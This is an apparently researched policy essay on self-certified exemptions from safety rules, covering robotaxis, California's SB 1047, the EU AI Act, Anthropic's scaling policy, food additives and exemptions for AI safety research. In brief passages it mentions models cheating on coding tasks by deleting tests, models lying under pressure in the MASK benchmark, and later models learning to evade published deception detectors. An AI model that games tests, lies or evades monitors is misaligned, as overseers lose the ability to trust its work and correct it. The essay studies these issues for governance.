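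The two questions are harder to separate for some parts than for others. A mirror is useless without a human driver, so a maker loses nothing by removing it. NHTSA could waive the wiper rules for Zoox because no person looks through the windshield, but the vehicle's sensors still have to work in the rain, and no federal standard tests whether they do. Zoox has already recalled software because of how its vehicles handled heavy smoke, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. The ban on driving in bad weather covers some of this risk by keeping the vehicles off the road rather than by testing them.

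It is even harder to show that leaving out the brake pedal is safe. A computer may stop the vehicle as quickly as any person could, which satisfies the comparison on braking. But a pedal also lets a person in the car stop it if the computer fails to notice a hazard. Leaving it out is harmless only if the computer rarely makes such mistakes, or if something else can stop the vehicle in time. The safety claim for the missing pedal therefore depends partly on how well the computer drives, which NHTSA says it has no performance requirements to judge.

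NHTSA also examines the automated driving system, but less formally. In its guidance, the agency suggests that applicants describe how much they have tested the system, where it can operate, what crashes it has had and how it responds to emergencies. It also suggests that they include their safety case and the results of any outside assessment. NHTSA can use this material to decide whether an exemption is in the public interest and what conditions to attach. Applicants may leave it out, but NHTSA is then likely to ask more questions and take longer to decide.

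NHTSA scrutinizes the automated driver mostly after approval. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency still wants to make sure that the system works properly and can "pull the exemption" if it sees major safety problems (Aletihad, 2026). The monthly reports will give NHTSA evidence about how the vehicles drive, a considerable advantage over a paper application. But Zoox collects the data, and because there is no performance standard, NHTSA has to decide for itself how many lane departures are too many. Zoox had 105 vehicles when NHTSA approved the exemption, too few to show within a reasonable time whether fatal crashes are rarer than with human drivers.

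This arrangement is defensible for a first deployment, because nobody can learn how robotaxis behave in traffic without putting some on the road, and the cap limits the damage if they drive badly. It would be a poor basis for approving tens of thousands of vehicles.

### Changes to the programme and to the cap

On the day it approved Zoox's exemption, NHTSA also made exemptions easier to get. A new rule lets the agency exempt vehicles that a company built before the approval, not just those built afterward, so Zoox can use its existing fleet for paid rides. The July guidance replaced older instructions. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* also announced that the agency was reviewing Robomart's application for a low-speed vehicle with no human driver on board.

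None of this raised the cap of 2,500 vehicles a year, which only Congress can change. In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the cap in stages to 100,000, but the Senate never passed it. More recent efforts in Congress to update vehicle law for automated driving have apparently stalled, according to Baker Donelson.

The BUILD 250 Act, a draft House bill of 18 May 2026, would require more specific evidence about the automated driving system than Part 555 does, though only for commercial vehicles such as trucks. The maker would have to produce a safety case showing that the automated vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. It would also have to explain how it tested the system and how the vehicle detects pedestrians and comes to a safe stop.

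NHTSA may make the cap irrelevant without action by Congress. It has proposed changes to the standards on brakes, wipers, defrosters and gear shifting, and it plans to revise those on mirrors and several other parts. In October 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for manual turn-signal controls in vehicles that only a computer can drive, with comments open until 26 November, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. NHTSA expects that makers may no longer need individual exemptions once the revisions are complete. Vehicles without pedals could then comply with the standards, and a maker could sell any number of them.

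Removing rules about parts that serve no purpose is sensible, but a company that no longer needs an exemption would also escape its conditions. These include the limit of 2,500 vehicles, the monthly reports and NHTSA's power to stop the fleet under the Zoox decision. NHTSA would still receive reports of serious crashes and could still order recalls, but both usually come after something has gone wrong.

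NHTSA asked for comments on a framework for judging automated drivers in December 2020 and still has no performance standard. It is now funding a three-year, $5 million consortium with an industry standards body to help write one. Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029, although three years from the July announcement would be mid-2029. If NHTSA finishes revising the equipment standards first, makers could put unlimited numbers of these vehicles on the road before there is any federal standard for how well they drive.

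## What happens when a developer certifies its own exemption?

When a developer certifies its own exemption, the exemption starts at once, and any mistake in it lasts until somebody finds it. Zoox, by contrast, waited more than 11 months for NHTSA's decision before it could charge for a ride. Self-certification removes that wait for honest and dishonest developers alike. The main defence against false claims is the threat of punishment, which works only if the penalty is large enough to offset the chance of not being caught. Even then, it does little to prevent honest mistakes.

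### California's limited duty exemption

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have applied to "covered models", which the June version defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Their developers would have had to guard them against theft, be able to shut them down completely, write a safety protocol with specific tests, and report safety incidents. But a developer could have avoided most of these duties by deciding for itself that its model was harmless. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, an analysis of an early version, calls this decision a "positive safety determination". The drafters later renamed it the limited duty exemption.

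The 5 June text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked any hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a safety margin and allow for changes others might make to the model after training. Earlier wording had required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such a capability. The June text replaced this and added that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

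A developer could conclude that its model was exempt by comparing it with another. The model qualified if it was no more capable in general than a smaller model that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, or than another model that already had the exemption. This resembles the EU code's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models, but the reference model could be one that only its own developer had assessed, so one mistaken exemption could have supported several more.

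The developer then had to send the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, a certificate, signed under penalty of perjury, that gave the basis for its decision. The division did not have to approve the certificate. Some opponents claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others would misuse a model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that a person commits perjury in California only by stating something they know to be false, so an honest mistake would not be perjury.

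The California Chamber of Commerce made a better objection in April, arguing that the certainty a developer needed was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain" (CalChamber, 2024). An executive who has to swear to something that nobody can know will either refuse to sign or swear to a belief. If most executives swore to a belief, the certificates would have shown how confident companies were, which is much less useful than evidence of what their models could do.

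The bill treated a developer that made a good-faith error as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties. A developer that discovered its error 45 days after training ended was therefore unprotected and had a reason not to report it.

An Assembly committee removed the exemption in June 2024. One of the two reasons given in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) is that developers had to judge a model before training it, "that is, before it exists". The committee quoted the Chamber's complaint that this was a catch-22, because a developer couldn't know whether a model qualified without training it, and couldn't train it without knowing.

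The Chamber overstated this, because the June text didn't require anyone to make a determination in advance. A developer could start training with all the safeguards in place and claim the exemption later. Still, early claims were the most valuable, because they spared the developer the safeguards during training, and they had the least evidence behind them.

The committee's other reason was that the bill treated models above the threshold as inherently risky, so exempting some of them entirely made little sense. This is less convincing, because any compute threshold will catch some harmless models. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the bill, criticizes the change for making the bill more burdensome without improving safety. But the added burden would have been small at first, because the threshold was about ten times the compute of the largest models of the time, and the committee wanted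 the division to be able to adjust it from 2027.

The committee also closed an exemption that needed no certificate. The bill exempted "derivative" models from most duties, and an unmodified copy counted as a derivative. A developer could have trained a model, copied it to other hardware and treated the copy as exempt.

The committee proposed replacing the limited duty exemption with a requirement that every developer of a covered model assess its risks and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before release. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists an amended version dated 20 June, two days after the hearing. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), so California never tried either approach.

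### Europe's list of high-risk uses

A similar exemption did become law in the EU AI Act. Besides setting rules for general-purpose models, the Act regulates AI systems by use. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses in fields such as employment, education and migration. A system built for one of these uses normally counts as high-risk, and its provider must manage its risks, control the quality of its data and test it before selling it.

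Article 6(3) lets the provider declare that a listed system is not high-risk after all. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must intend the system to do at least one of four things:

- Perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming forms by department.
- Improve the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished report.
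- Detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A program that flags unusual marks by a teacher might qualify.
- Prepare for an assessment, for instance by translating an applicant's documents.

The exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. On a plain reading, however, a provider qualifies by meeting one of the four conditions and doesn't have to measure the risk separately.

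The conditions depend on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so much of the evidence is the provider's description of its own product. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applications, with the most promising first. Its manual describes this as preparation for the recruiter's assessment, but if a recruiter with 800 applications reads only the first 50, the tool has in effect rejected the other 750 applicants.

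Under the Act, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example their work performance or reliability, so a tool that ranks applicants almost certainly qualifies. This exclusion is the strongest part of Article 6(3), because an inspector can examine what a program does with personal data much more easily than what its maker intended.

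Under Article 6(4), the provider must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities if they ask. It does not need anyone's approval. The exemption is therefore a form of notification, one level above pure self-certification.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a June briefing on the negotiations, reports that the Commission proposed deleting the registration duty but the Parliament and the Council both restored it. The final law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to enter less information but calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". That seems right, because an authority can't ask for an assessment it doesn't know about. Without the database, it would have to come across the product, realise that the use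 is on the list, and then work out why the provider was not following the rules.

Article 80 lets national market surveillance authorities correct a wrong claim. An authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the provider has misclassified it. If the system turns out to be high-risk, the authority orders the provider to comply and can set a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to get round the rules. Authorities can use the database to choose which systems to check, but the article doesn't require them to check a fixed share.

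It will be some time before anyone knows how well this works. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's guide, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, says the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the original date as 2 August 2026, so the Omnibus delayed the rules by 16 months. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the rules apply also get a grace period, so their providers may not need to claim an exemption.

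### A company that writes its own limit

In a voluntary safety policy, the same company writes the limit, decides when an exception applies and judges whether it has complied. Anthropic's policy is a good example because the company has explained its exceptions in unusual detail. Until February 2026, it had pledged to pause development if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped the pledge.

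Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old pledge always contained an escape clause. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a global catastrophe. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Many readers still thought the pledge was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

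Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, commits the company to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
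- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, whether its lead is significant and whether the argument is strong. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other companies already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. Outside review is required only if the trust requests it, or if the company's risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't stop a release.

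Anthropic can also change the policy, and did so four times between February and July 2026. Under the July revision, the threshold for highly capable models would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down enough to keep overall progress steady. This is defensible because the test is meant to detect runaway acceleration, but a regulated company cannot normally rewrite the definition that decides when its duties begin.

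Anthropic's first reason for the new approach is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one stopped while the others continued, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Its second reason is that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Any company that certifies its own exemption has a similar incentive, which grows as the duty gets stricter.

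Williams and Freund reply that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They add that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a published report admitting high risk is not. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it will "effectively be grading its own homework". Even so, they came to see the change more favourably because they doubted the company would ever have paused and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep.

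Anthropic is right that a pause by one company may achieve little, but its exception applies in a close race, when safeguards are most likely to suffer. Suppose three companies with equally good models all adopted this policy. None would have a clear lead, and if none had strong evidence that the other two were safe, neither commitment would require any of them to delay, so the race could continue with all three in full compliance. Anthropic accepts that the best solution would be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

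The policy allows more caution than it requires. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and in November 2026 it paused the general release of new frontier models. That counts in its favour, but the pause was voluntary, so Anthropic can also decide to end it.

### Food additives that companies declared safe

American food law has a much longer record of self-certified safety than AI regulation does. Since 1958, a company has needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a new food additive, unless qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe for its intended use. The FDA has allowed companies to decide for themselves whether a substance meets this test, a practice known as self-affirmation. Its notification programme was voluntary, so companies could do this without telling the agency.

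Neltner and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe*, studied 451 notices that companies sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. They looked at who had made each safety decision:

| Who decided that the additive was safe | Share of notices |
|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 22.4% |
| An employee of a consulting firm that the manufacturer chose | 13.3% |
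| An expert panel that the manufacturer or its consultant chose | 64.3% |
| A standing panel that a third party chose | 0% |

Many of the panels shared the same experts. One person sat on 128 of the 290 panels, or 44 per cent, and 225 panels, or 78 per cent, included at least one of the ten experts who served most often.

The study examined who made the decisions and did not retest the substances, so it doesn't show that any additive was dangerous. A few people may have served so often because few others had the right expertise. But a panel member who rejected a client's additive could expect fewer invitations, and experiments on paid auditors have shown that this kind of pressure can matter. The study covers only the decisions that companies chose to show the FDA, and there is little reason to expect that the ones they kept to themselves were more independent.

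An AI developer could do the same by hiring three professors to sign its safety case. This would still be close to self-certification, because the developer would have chosen the professors and could choose others next time.

In March 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore a rule that would end self-affirmation. Later that year, the government's regulatory agenda included a proposed rule to make notices mandatory. Neither step changed what companies could do, since that takes a final rule or a new law. With mandatory notices, the FDA would know which substances to question, but companies could still choose their own experts. BIS went further in November 2026, when it stopped chip foundries from vouching for Chinese designers' chips.

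### When a false claim pays

Whether punishment deters false claims depends on what a false claim is worth, how likely the authorities are to detect it, and the size of the penalty. Suppose an exemption is worth €50 million to a developer, in costs avoided and earlier sales, and the authorities catch one false claim in five. Both figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured either for AI. A developer that cares only about money would make the false claim if the fine were below €250 million, because the expected penalty, 20 per cent of the fine, would then be less than €50 million.

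In general, the fine must exceed *G* / *q*, where *G* is the gain from the false claim and *q* is the probability of detection. This assumes that the developer keeps its gain even if caught. If the authorities also take the gain away, the developer has an 80 per cent chance of keeping €50 million, an expected gain of €40 million, so a fine above €200 million is enough.

For breaches of a high-risk provider's main duties, Article 99 of the AI Act generally sets the same maximum fine as for general-purpose models, which for a large company is 3 per cent of turnover. Larger companies therefore face larger fines for the same false claim:

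| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Detection rate needed to deter a €50 million false claim |
|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | €30 million | No rate is high enough |
| €5 billion | €150 million | Above 33% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | Above 17% |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | Above 3% |

At a detection rate of 20 per cent, the maximum fine deters this claim only if the company's turnover is above about €8.3 billion. The table overstates the law's deterrent effect, because authorities need not impose the maximum. But a smaller company would usually gain less than €50 million from an exemption, and an order to withdraw a product can cost more than a fine.

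California's penalties were lower. Under SB 1047, a first violation could cost a developer up to 10 per cent of what it had spent on the model, excluding labour, which would be $20 million for a $200 million model. California later passed a narrower law, SB 53, which bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Amendments cut that bill's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A $1 million fine would not deter a company that stood to gain $50 million from one false statement, even if it were certain to be caught.

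The penalty for perjury is different because it falls on the person who signs. An executive may get little of the $50 million but could go to prison, so even a small chance of detection might be enough to deter a false statement. Having to sign also gives the executive a reason to question the engineers first. This was a strength of SB 1047's exemption, though perjury covered only statements the signer knew to be false.

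Regulators can also raise the chance of detection, which may be easier than raising fines. If the authorities caught 40 per cent of false claims instead of 20, the necessary fine would fall from €250 million to €125 million. The EU database should help, as should protection for employees who report violations, which SB 1047 also included. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and a false statement is harder to hide when that many people can recognise it.

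Authorities can also catch more false claims by continuing to check over several years. With a separate 20 per cent chance of detection each year, they would catch about 67 per cent of false claims within five years. The fine needed to deter a false claim with a one-off gain of €50 million would then be about €74 million. This is a good reason to make developers keep their test records for years, although a dangerous system may cause harm in the first month.

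### Honest mistakes

A developer that believes its own claim doesn't expect a penalty, so a larger fine may not change its decision. Suppose 100 of the systems that developers test are dangerous, and the test misses 10 per cent of them. Ten dangerous systems then get exemptions although nobody has lied. If developers run three such tests on each system, with independent errors, and rely on the most favourable result, the number rises to about 27. They may not regard this as cheating, because it is easy to find flaws in two unfavourable tests when a third is favourable.

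Heavier penalties could make developers test more carefully. They could also discourage developers from claiming exemptions for harmless systems, and give a developer that discovers a mistake a reason to hide it. Lawmakers therefore have to decide how to treat a developer that was wrong but did not lie.

SB 1047 excused good-faith errors that the developer reported in time. SB 53 protects a false statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so a careless developer can still be punished. That is an improvement, because excusing every sincere belief rewards companies for not checking carefully. Under Article 80 of the AI Act, the authority can order a provider to comply without proving that it lied, and a provider that made an honest mistake can avoid a fine by correcting it on time. Of the three, Article 80 deals best with honest error, provided that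 the authority notices the mistake.

Correcting a mistaken exemption later helps more with some harms than with others. If a hiring tool turns out to be high-risk, the provider can fix it and employers can reconsider some of the people it rejected, although others will have lost the job for good. Nobody can undo a biological attack or recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. SB 1047's exemption concerned harms of that kind, and it relied mainly on developers to discover their own honest mistakes within 30 days of finishing training.

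## Can safety research be exempted from a limit without exempting capability research?

Safety research can be only partly separated from capability research. Safety research aims to make AI systems less dangerous, and capability research aims to make them able to do more, but the two often share training runs, code and methods. A developer can honestly describe many projects either way, so an exemption for safety research will usually free some capability research too. Some proposals disregard a project's purpose and instead limit how capable a model may become or how much computation a run may use, or require the developer to publish whatever it does under the exemption. These conditions are easier to check, but each still lets some capability research through or stops some useful safety work.

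### Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay

Anthropic's 14-day wait keeps a new frontier model out of research on more capable successors, but exempts safety and security work. On the same day, 30 November 2026, the company announced a delay in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that pre-training of the next model will not start until at least January, a delay of six weeks or more. Smaller-scale research on training continues in the meantime.

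Developers use the smaller runs to work out how to train a large model. A team could test a new training method in December and use it in the large run in January. The delay therefore postpones the next model, but not all the research that will make that model more capable.

According to The Straits Times, Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. He said the delay had let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is some evidence that the company used the time for safety, although the count doesn't show how serious the issues were. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and it will judge that progress itself.

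The 14-day wait addresses a feedback loop in which each new model speeds up research on the next. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unfriendly commentary on his essay. Researchers can keep using the old model during the wait, so how much it slows research depends on how much better the new model is.

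The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one would raise it to 2.2 times the unaided speed. By using the old model for 14 days, the company loses 2.8 days of unaided progress (14 × 0.2), or 1.4 days at its current speed. If the new model would raise the speed to ten times, the company loses 112 days of unaided progress (14 × 8), or 56 days at its current speed. These figures are illustrative, but a short wait is a reasonable design because the company loses little progress in ordinary conditions and much more when research is about to accelerate sharply.

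Misclassifying a project also does the most damage in that second case, because even a few days' help from the new model would then be worth weeks of ordinary research. Yet the account in The Straits Times does not mention METR or any other outside body having the power to overrule Anthropic on what counts as safety work.

Evaluators inside the company could help if they have enough access. The AI blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Without seeing the plans for the next model, an evaluator can't tell whether a monitoring tool has become part of those plans.

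### A longer legal wait and OpenAI's evolving limits

Amodei wants Congress to consider a much longer wait than Anthropic has adopted. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. Freedom Bunker adds that a qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic's own wait is currently less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends, though the company may lengthen it over time. The Straits Times attributes the gap to investor pressure on AI companies.

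A longer wait makes the exemption more valuable. In the milder example above, a 90-day wait would set the company back nine days at its current speed instead of 1.4, so it would gain more by calling a doubtful project safety work. A law would therefore need a better definition of safety work than a voluntary promise does, and someone outside the company to apply it.

Whoever decides which projects qualify may need more than written descriptions. thezvi says that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and another "for real", and he worries that any company could game a required risk report if it chose to. A form explaining why a project counts as safety research would be at least as easy to game. Brivael Le Pogam, an AI video company co-founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, worries instead about the regulator, which he considers the plan's single point of failure.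 An official who can decide which research is safety research has a good deal of power over what companies may study.

On the same day, OpenAI published a different kind of proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

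OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely continuations, so a lower score means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own figures as logarithms the week before. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.5 to 2.1.

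OpenAI proposes no exemption for safety research, and a limit of this kind might not need one, because it can be applied without judging a team's motives. A team that adapts an existing model to watch for cheating doesn't improve the underlying model's predictions, so it stays within the limit. A team that wants a stronger underlying model has to stop at the limit, even if it wants the model for safety experiments.

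Perplexity is a weak measure for setting a limit because, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it covers only pre-training. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, but the two scored about the same because OpenAI had made most of its progress in later stages of training. A company that had reached a perplexity limit could therefore continue capability research on those later stages. Scores also vary with the test data and with how a model splits text into pieces, which makes them hard to compare across companies. Pachocki's proposal would need measurements besides perplexity, which it does allow.

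Constantin notes that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Developers would also still have to make safety claims, because they could pass each threshold only by showing that their safeguards were good enough. That would give companies a reason to pay for safety research, but also a reason to exaggerate the results.

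### Why the purpose of research is hard to verify

The same training method can make a model both safer and more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used people's ratings to make OpenAI's GPT-3 more helpful, truthful and harmless. Raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained in this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI soon used the technique in ChatGPT. An exemption for safety research in 2022 would very probably have covered this work, because it was research on aligning models with what people want.

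Code can be just as ambiguous. A program that gives a model 500 hacking tasks and scores its attempts measures a dangerous ability. If the developer feeds those scores back to the model as rewards, the same program trains it to hack. That change may take only a few lines of code. Similarly, a monitor that catches a model cheating on programming tasks, say by deleting the tests it was supposed to pass, is a safety tool, but it also makes training more efficient because the developer no longer rewards the model for fake solutions.

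An inspector who reads the code and the records of a run can find out what a company did. Techniques for verifying declared computing work might one day confirm this without relying on the company's word. But the inspector can't tell from the records what the company will do with the result. The company may not know yet either, since it can store a finished model for months and then find a second use for it.

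When researchers classify their own work, the exemption can expand to cover more projects even if no one lies. A team that believes in its project, and would have to wait 90 days if it counted as capability research, will tend to notice the project's safety benefits. Penalties do little to prevent this kind of honest mistake.

Some research is easy to classify. Fixing a flaw in the system that stores a model's weights is security work, and testing whether a finished model will help with a biological weapon is safety work, as long as nobody trains a model on the results. An exemption could list activities like these and require approval for anything that changes a model or produces training data. The approval requirement would delay some valuable safety research, including much of the work on making models honest, but an outsider could check most claims by looking at what the team did.

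### The Safetywashing study

Another approach is to judge research by its results. If a project raises a model's safety score only by making it more capable in general, the project has a weak claim to a safety exemption. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how many common safety benchmarks can distinguish such gains from progress specific to safety. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

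The researchers first gave each of several dozen language models a single capability score. To compute it, they applied principal component analysis to the models' results on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. This method finds the weighted combination of results that varies most across the models. A single combination accounted for most of the variation, because models that do well on one such test tend to do well on the others.

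They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' results on a safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 would mean that general capability and the safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order, 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated, and −1 would mean that they were opposite.

Several well-known safety benchmarks ranked models mostly in order of capability. The correlation with capability was around 0.8 for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, and for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Ratings of chatbot answers and scores on difficult question sets used to study how people might supervise stronger models were also closely related to capability. Scores on social bias tests were much less so. On a benchmark of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as less safe because they had more of that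 knowledge.

Whether progress in calibration looks distinct from progress in capability can depend on how calibration is measured. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a well-calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. The Brier score tracked capability very closely, because it also improves when a model gets more answers right, while a measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy did not track capability as closely. A developer seeking an exemption for calibration work could choose the Brier score and show steady progress simply by training larger models.

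A regulator could use the study's method as a filter, and refuse to accept a benchmark as evidence of safety research if ordinary scaling improves scores on it. The filter should not be the only test. A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful, since a model that gives fewer false answers about medicines is safer for patients even if it improved because it is more capable. Nor does a low correlation show that a benchmark measures anything important. The correlations also describe the models available in 2024, before most of today's reasoning models, and they compare whole models rather than individual research projects.

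Later work by some of the same researchers shows that a better benchmark can separate the two. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure honesty separately from accuracy. They first ask a model a question neutrally to establish its belief, then pressure it to answer differently, for example by casting it as a company's spokesman. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief, whether or not the belief is true. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A method that raises honesty on this test without changing general capability has a much stronger claim to be safety research than one that raises a TruthfulQA score.

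But the comparison is possible only after the training run. A regulator could use it to withdraw an exemption or refuse the next one, but not to decide whether the first run should start.

### Reserving compute for safety and publishing the work

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested a way to avoid judging the purpose of research. One of its four options would require each company to use at least a set share of its computing power, for example 70 per cent, to run models for outside customers, and another share, for example 25 per cent, for "transparent" safety work. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check the shares. They would also check that the company had published all the code and outputs from the safety share, with limited exceptions, so they wouldn't have to decide whether the work was really about safety.

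The idea is that if a rule requires a company to share its results with competitors, the company has little reason to do capability research worth keeping secret. Outsiders could also read the published code and spot obvious violations.

With those example figures, at most 5 per cent of the computing power is left for everything else, including unpublished capability research. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have 250,000 for safety and at most 50,000 for the rest. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 50,000 H100s perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which is 15 times the EU's threshold. The rule would therefore slow a large company without stopping it. If the company diverted a fifth of its safety computing power to capability research, it would double the amount available for such research.

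A publication requirement works best against research that is valuable only while it is secret, and less well against discoveries a company is willing to share. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and its competitors built on it. A company that trails the leaders, or that gives its models away to attract developers, may lose little by publishing a capability result. The requirement would then spread the discovery to everyone, and frontier capabilities would advance faster than if the company had kept it private.

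Requiring companies to publish accidental breakthroughs made with their safety compute conflicts with one of the AI Futures Project's own arguments for domestic limits. The project expects the limits to slow Chinese companies too, partly because the American algorithms they could steal would be less advanced. Chinese companies could use a published breakthrough without having to steal it.

Some safety research has to stay secret for a while. A team that finds a way to jailbreak every major model should give the developers time to fix the flaw before publishing the method. Tests of biological knowledge may contain the information they are meant to keep from attackers. Publishing the details of a deception detector could help later models evade it, because developers train models on text from the internet. The "limited exceptions" presumably exist for cases like these, but each one brings back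 the problem of classification, because an auditor would have to decide whether a result the company called too dangerous to publish was in fact dangerous or only commercially valuable.

That is still easier than classifying all research, because there are fewer projects and the auditor can examine a finished result. The exceptions would be safer if they had an end date, or if the company had to give the secret material to a government testing centre. Otherwise the most valuable capability work would tend to end up in the unpublished part.

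A company required to devote a minimum share of its computing power to safety research could also comply without doing much for safety. It could fill its quota with huge, repetitive experiments and publish so much output that nobody reads it. The requirement guarantees only that the computing power is used, which is loosely related to results, and some of the best safety research may need more skilled people instead of more chips.

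The AI Futures Project's best protection against these problems is that it would have the government separately measure how fast frontier capabilities were rising and adjust the required shares in response. The government might use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, along with private tests that companies can't prepare for. If capabilities rose quickly while companies claimed to be using a quarter of their compute for safety, officials could tighten the rule without proving that anyone had mislabelled a project. But an honest company would face the same tighter rule as one that had cheated.

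Another of the four options is closer to Anthropic's 14-day wait, but much longer. Companies could use a model for AI research and development only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. An auditor can check when training finished much more easily than the purpose of a project, but would still have to recognise which uses of a newer model count as AI research. If safety research were exempt, the auditor would have to judge purpose as well, and companies would be under intense pressure to use the exemption throughout the nine months. Without an exemption, safety teams would have to study the newest models with the help of much older ones.

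### Exempt classes under binding caps

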